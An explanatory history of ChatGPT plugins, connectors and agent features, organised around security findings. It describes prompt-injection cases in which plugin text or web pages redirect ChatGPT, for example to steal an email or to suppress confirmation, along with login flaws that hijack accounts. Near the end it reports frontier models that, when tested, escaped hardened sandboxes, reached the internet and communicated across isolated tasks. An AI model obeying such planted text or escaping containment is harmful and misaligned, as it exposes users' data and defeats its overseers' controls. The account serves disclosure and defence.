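A milder case involved AMZPRO, a plugin that helped people write product descriptions for Amazon. Its description for the model included an instruction to reply in English. With AMZPRO switched on, the researchers asked in Urdu for a description of some shoes, and ChatGPT answered in English without calling the plugin. Active plugins shared one context, so an instruction meant for one could affect the rest of the chat. A dishonest developer could have used the same method to do something worse than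 change the language.

Iqbal and colleagues also found signs that OpenAI was not enforcing its rules. For example, OpenAI banned plugins from putting instructions for ChatGPT in their responses, but a plugin called AI Agents returned a field labelled as instructions. Another plugin asked users for money, which OpenAI prohibited at the time. The researchers cite a post indicating that a single reviewer handled all published plugins.

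The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI before publishing. OpenAI thanked them but said it had "determined that the issues do not pose a security risk to the platform". It directed them to a different form for reporting hallucinations and ignored instructions. The researchers replied that the issues did pose a risk to users and plugins as well as to the platform.

OpenAI's answer may be defensible if "the platform" means only its own servers, because a plugin that collects the password to a user's server does not endanger OpenAI's. But in March OpenAI had presented its safeguards as protection against people who would "defraud, mislead, or abuse others", and most of the risks the researchers reported fall on users. At least one plugin developer had also told OpenAI about a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and Iqbal and colleagues write that OpenAI did not fix it.

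A team that included researchers at the University of Queensland later ran a larger survey of faults in how developers had built their plugins. It covered 1,038 plugins between November 2023 and April 2024. The team found that 368 of them (35 percent) could leak the developer's credentials, such as the keys that give access to a service. Access control was broken in 173 (17 percent), meaning that the server did not properly check whether the sender of a request was entitled to what it asked for. The team also found that 271 (26 percent) linked to legal documents that users could not open. A plugin can have more than one of these faults, so the figures cannot be added together to get the number of faulty plugins.

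The two surveys checked for different things, so it is hard to infer a trend from them. A plugin with an honest developer and a harmless purpose might pass the first and fail the second because it exposed a key publicly.

### Risks missing from OpenAI's list

Researchers found the clearest evidence for prompt injection, one of the four problems OpenAI reported from its red-teaming. PDF Exporter is an example of how a plugin could misuse the information it received, though nobody showed that it had. The evidence is weaker for the other two problems, sending fraudulent or spam emails and bypassing safety restrictions. Rehberger's attack stole an email but did not send any, and AMZPRO changed ChatGPT's language but did not get it to do anything OpenAI had trained it to refuse.

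OpenAI offered its four findings as examples. All four concern what a plugin or a model might do, and none covers leaked keys or broken access control. Many of the flaws researchers found were ordinary mistakes in web software, and an attacker could use some of them without ChatGPT.

One early case involved example code that OpenAI gave plugin developers. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Recent Expansion of ChatGPT Capabilities Unfortunately Includes a Cybersecurity Vulnerability* (2023) quotes Matthew Remacle of GreyNoise, which tracks internet attacks, who was concerned about the code's security. The problem was a known flaw in a separate tool for machine learning and analytics. Developers who copied the example could copy the flaw too.

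*Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites* (Carmel, 2024) describes three more flaws, which Salt Labs, a security company's research division, found in 2023. All three involve the short secret code that a plugin's website gives ChatGPT when a user logs in. Anyone who has the code can use the plugin as that user.

The first flaw was in ChatGPT. After a login, the plugin's website sent the user back to ChatGPT with the code, and ChatGPT installed the plugin without properly checking that the user had started the process. An attacker could begin an installation, stop before the last step and send the final link to someone else. If that person clicked it, ChatGPT would install the attacker's plugin on their account without asking, and the plugin could then receive their messages. The usual defence is to attach a random value at the start and check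 it at the end, but the value OpenAI attached was guessable.

PluginLab, whose software developers used to build plugins, had a worse flaw. Its server would issue a login code for any user without checking who was asking. An attacker needed only the victim's email address, from which PluginLab derived its user IDs. Carmel's team used this flaw to read a test victim's private GitHub project through a plugin called AskTheCode. The attack did not require the victim to click on anything, and dozens of other plugins used the same software.

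The third flaw was in several plugins, including one from Kesem AI. That plugin's login page sent the code to whatever address the link specified, so attackers could write a link that sent the code to their own address. Web developers have known about this mistake for years. Carmel complained that OpenAI's documentation explained how to build the login but included little about securing it, and asked for a warning to developers.

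Salt Labs told OpenAI about the ChatGPT flaw on July 10, 2023, and told PluginLab and Kesem AI about theirs in September. All three companies had fixed the flaws by late February 2024, and Salt Labs published the details in March. PluginLab said it had investigated and found no compromised user data, and TechTarget reported that the researchers had seen no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaws. The OECD classed the flaws as a hazard rather than an incident in *Critical Security Flaws in ChatGPT Plugins Exposed User Data and Accounts* (2024), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, because nobody had reported actual harm.

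## How access widened, why plugins ended and what became of the limits

On May 12, 2023, 50 days after the launch, OpenAI made its first big expansion of access when it began opening browsing and third-party plugins to all subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which cost $20 a month. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a dated list of changes to the product, described both features as experimental and explained how to switch them on. The entry has nothing about what OpenAI had learned from the alpha.

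OpenAI already knew of a security reason to wait. Rehberger had reported on April 9 that images in ChatGPT's answers could leak a conversation, and the flaw was still unfixed when every subscriber got access. The Independent noted that the beta came just days after an overhaul at Google. Competition is a plausible motive for not waiting, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

The plugin store also grew fast, from 12 plugins at launch to more than 70 on May 12 and 268 by June 6, when Iqbal and colleagues counted them. Security findings led to some rule changes, such as the confirmation requirement that followed Rehberger's email attack, but there is no sign that the findings slowed the expansion.

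### The browser's suspension

OpenAI pulled back most clearly on its own browser. It added browsing to the mobile app on June 22 and switched it off everywhere on July 3. The company said the browser sometimes displayed content "in ways we don't want", for example by giving users the full text of a page when they asked for it.

That mainly hurts publishers, who lose a visitor whenever ChatGPT reproduces a whole article. OpenAI didn't say in the notice whether any had complained. Still, gradual release is supposed to work this way. People used the product, a problem appeared, and OpenAI withdrew the feature, although the problem wasn't one of the four red-team findings in the announcement. OpenAI kept the browser off for 12 weeks because of the copied pages, but told Rehberger that it planned no changes in response to leaked conversations.

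The suspension did not cover third-party plugins that read web pages. Analytics India Magazine's *Did OpenAI Just Kill Plugins?* argued that the browser's absence had created an opportunity for them. If so, the suspension may have led some users to tools like WebPilot, which Rehberger had used to steal an email.

On July 6, three days after the browser went offline, OpenAI began giving the code interpreter to all Plus subscribers. The order is strange if OpenAI based the timing on risk, because the code interpreter ran in a sandbox with no internet access, yet subscribers got it eight weeks after they got plugins that could send email. OpenAI gave no reason for the order in the release notes.

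Browsing returned for Plus subscribers on September 27 and left beta on October 17. In the September entry, OpenAI advertised up-to-date answers with links to sources but did not explain how it had stopped the browser from copying whole pages.

### Why third-party plugins ended

By then there were doubts about whether people wanted the other plugins. On June 8, Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, reported Altman's remark that plugins had not yet shown product-market fit, meaning that not enough people wanted the product as it was. The remark is second-hand, from a blog post that had already been taken down, but it matched Willison's experience. He used browsing and the code interpreter every day but had not found a third-party plugin that he kept using.

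Willison also quoted an explanation from Matt Rickard, who thought chat was the wrong way to use plugins. In his view, people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website, while those who don't will struggle to steer the model towards it by typing. According to Analytics India Magazine, the return of browsing hurt plugin developers further, because ChatGPT could now do most of what many of their products did.

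On November 6, 2023, OpenAI introduced GPTs, which let users combine instructions, extra knowledge and tools. A GPT could also have "actions", which connected it to an outside company's API much as a plugin had. The next day, Vumetric's *OpenAI confirms it's not killing off ChatGPT plugins for now* (2023) reported that OpenAI still supported plugins, but that a member of its developer relations team had hinted they would eventually become GPT actions.

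OpenAI began shutting plugins down four months later. According to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users could no longer install plugins or start new conversations with them from March 19, 2024, and could continue old conversations only until April 9. Zapier passed both dates on to its own customers.

OpenAI told users that it was closing the beta because so many people were using and building GPTs. According to Techopedia, the plugin store had just over 1,000 plugins during the beta, while the GPT Store already had more than 3 million GPTs. The comparison favors GPTs, because a plugin needed a working server, while a GPT could consist only of instructions, such as for teaching a board game. But the gap is so large that OpenAI's explanation is easy to believe. Salt Labs published its account of the login flaws in the month the store closed,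 but no evidence links the closure to security.

### Connectors, apps and plugins again

OpenAI's next way of linking ChatGPT to other services at first mostly let it read data from them. In May and June 2025, OpenAI added "connectors" to deep research, a mode that writes long answers with citations, which let the mode search a user's GitHub projects, Gmail or Dropbox files. Some users could also build their own connectors with the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for linking models to outside tools. OpenAI had predicted in its March 2023 announcement that open standards of this kind would emerge.

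In August 2025 Gmail became available in ordinary chats. Once a user had connected an account, ChatGPT consulted it whenever it seemed relevant, without the user selecting it each time. Updates in March 2026 let ChatGPT make new kinds of changes in services such as Notion and Dropbox, and from June it could send a message from a connected Gmail or Outlook account after the user had seen a draft.

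Starting with read access to email was more cautious than the approach in 2023, when Zapier's plugin offered access to thousands of apps from the start. OpenAI doesn't describe this order as a safety measure in the release notes, and may have started with reading because it was easier to build.

In December 2025 OpenAI renamed connectors "apps" and listed them in a directory to which developers could submit their own for review. In July 2026 it replaced that directory with a Plugin Directory, whose plugins can bundle apps with reusable instructions. In September it announced plans to retire custom GPTs, which had replaced the original plugins, and to let their owners move them to the new plugins.

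Connected apps can now also trigger tasks in ChatGPT. Since August 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers have been able to create a task that runs whenever a new Gmail message arrives. In Rehberger's 2023 attack, the victim had to ask ChatGPT to open the attacker's page, but with a task like this, a stranger can get text to the model just by sending an email. OpenAI says that actions requiring approval pause until the user reviews them, so the protection depends on which actions require approval.

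### Forms on websites

ChatGPT's browser can now submit forms, which the 2023 browser could not, even while logged in as the user. On August 25, 2026, OpenAI extended this to some websites that require an account, through ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks. OpenAI's examples include booking an appointment at a US motor vehicle office, signing up for a utility plan and filling in passport renewal forms.

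Several safeguards replaced the old restriction. Users control which sites the agent can visit. They type their passwords into a login screen that the model cannot see, and they can delete the browser's stored data. OpenAI says the agent will "always ask for confirmation before consequential actions", such as completing a payment or a reservation.

Hiding the password stops the model from leaking it, but does not limit what the model can do after the user has logged in. The session may stay open for later tasks. This brings back the "confused deputy" problem, since a page with hidden instructions might reach a model already logged in to the user's insurance account. The confirmation step is the main protection against that. OpenAI's entry does not explain whether separate software enforces this step or the model controls when to request confirmation. This matters because, as Rehberger showed,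 planted text can instruct a model not to request it.

When OpenAI introduced the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added monitoring for cases where an agent may have misread its instructions. The system can pause or stop the conversation for the user to review, without relying on the user to notice the problem first.

### Code and the internet

It is harder to say what became of the ban on internet access for code, because the ban applied to one sandbox and ChatGPT's models now run code in many places. OpenAI kept the code interpreter, renaming it Advanced Data Analysis in August 2023, and in December 2024 also let users run Python in canvas, a workspace for editing text and code.

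The bigger change came with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex Cloud gives each task its own isolated workspace, which resembles the 2023 design. But Codex can also work on a user's own computer, and since June 2026 a plugin has let it set up and work on a rented server at the hosting company DigitalOcean. OpenAI also offers "dots", agents that keep working between conversations and have their own cloud computers.

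OpenAI's entries on these products leave unclear whether code in ChatGPT's original sandbox can now reach the internet, but they show that the old rule against it no longer covers the whole product. In 2023, OpenAI alone controlled what the code could reach. Now, when code runs on a user's laptop or a rented server, its access depends partly on how the owner has set up the machine.

### When ChatGPT has to ask

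Confirmation has lasted better than the other two limits, but users now have more control over it. Since June 2026 they have been able to choose whether ChatGPT asks every time it uses a connected app, only before it changes something, or only before important changes. Some actions have stricter defaults. For example, ChatGPT asks users to approve the text and recipients before it sends anything through Apple's Messages app.

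The general default is looser. In September 2026, OpenAI described it as "Allow low-risk actions" and applied it to new connections to users' health data. ChatGPT can consult that data without asking each time, but must ask before doing something sensitive, such as emailing a running partner a training plan based on the data. OpenAI justified the change by saying that more than 70 percent of people using the health feature had already chosen not to be asked each time.

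That is evidence of what users find convenient, but only weak evidence of what is safe. The weak point is the same as in 2023, when Rehberger's email attack needed only read actions. A rule that treats reading as low-risk needs another safeguard to keep private data from leaking.

One such safeguard is Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that OpenAI made available to all logged-in users on June 4, 2026. It restricts live browsing, deep research, file downloads, ChatGPT's agent mode, and some images from the web. Most of these could carry data out of a conversation, as images did in Rehberger's first leak.

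Lockdown Mode makes it harder for stolen data to leave, but an attacker's text can still reach the model, and the model can still obey it. OpenAI describes the setting as a way "to help reduce the risk" of data theft through prompt injection, which does not suggest that the problem is solved. If OpenAI could reliably stop the model from following planted instructions, few people would need to give up live browsing to protect their data. OpenAI made a similar trade with its code sandbox in 2023, but Lockdown Mode protects only those who turn it on.

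### Models in training

OpenAI's strictest rule on internet access now applies to models that the public can't use yet. In October 2026, Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported that the company was taking this step after a series of incidents. (Frontier models are the most capable ones.)

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published the same day, explains that these research settings differ from those in which customers use released models, partly because a model still in development may not have finished its safety training. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to contain a program), reach the internet by new routes, and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

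These findings are also relevant to the 2023 sandbox, which worked only as long as the model could not break out. That assumption was much safer for ChatGPT in 2023 than for the models OpenAI was testing in 2026.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, sets out different protections for each stage of a model's life. During research, OpenAI contains the model in a sandbox. When its own staff use the model, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, it tries to guard against misuse and misalignment across many more users. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, adds that training stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

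The offline rule covers training and does not restrict ChatGPT, so a model that OpenAI trained without live internet access can browse websites and fill in a customer's passport renewal form after release.
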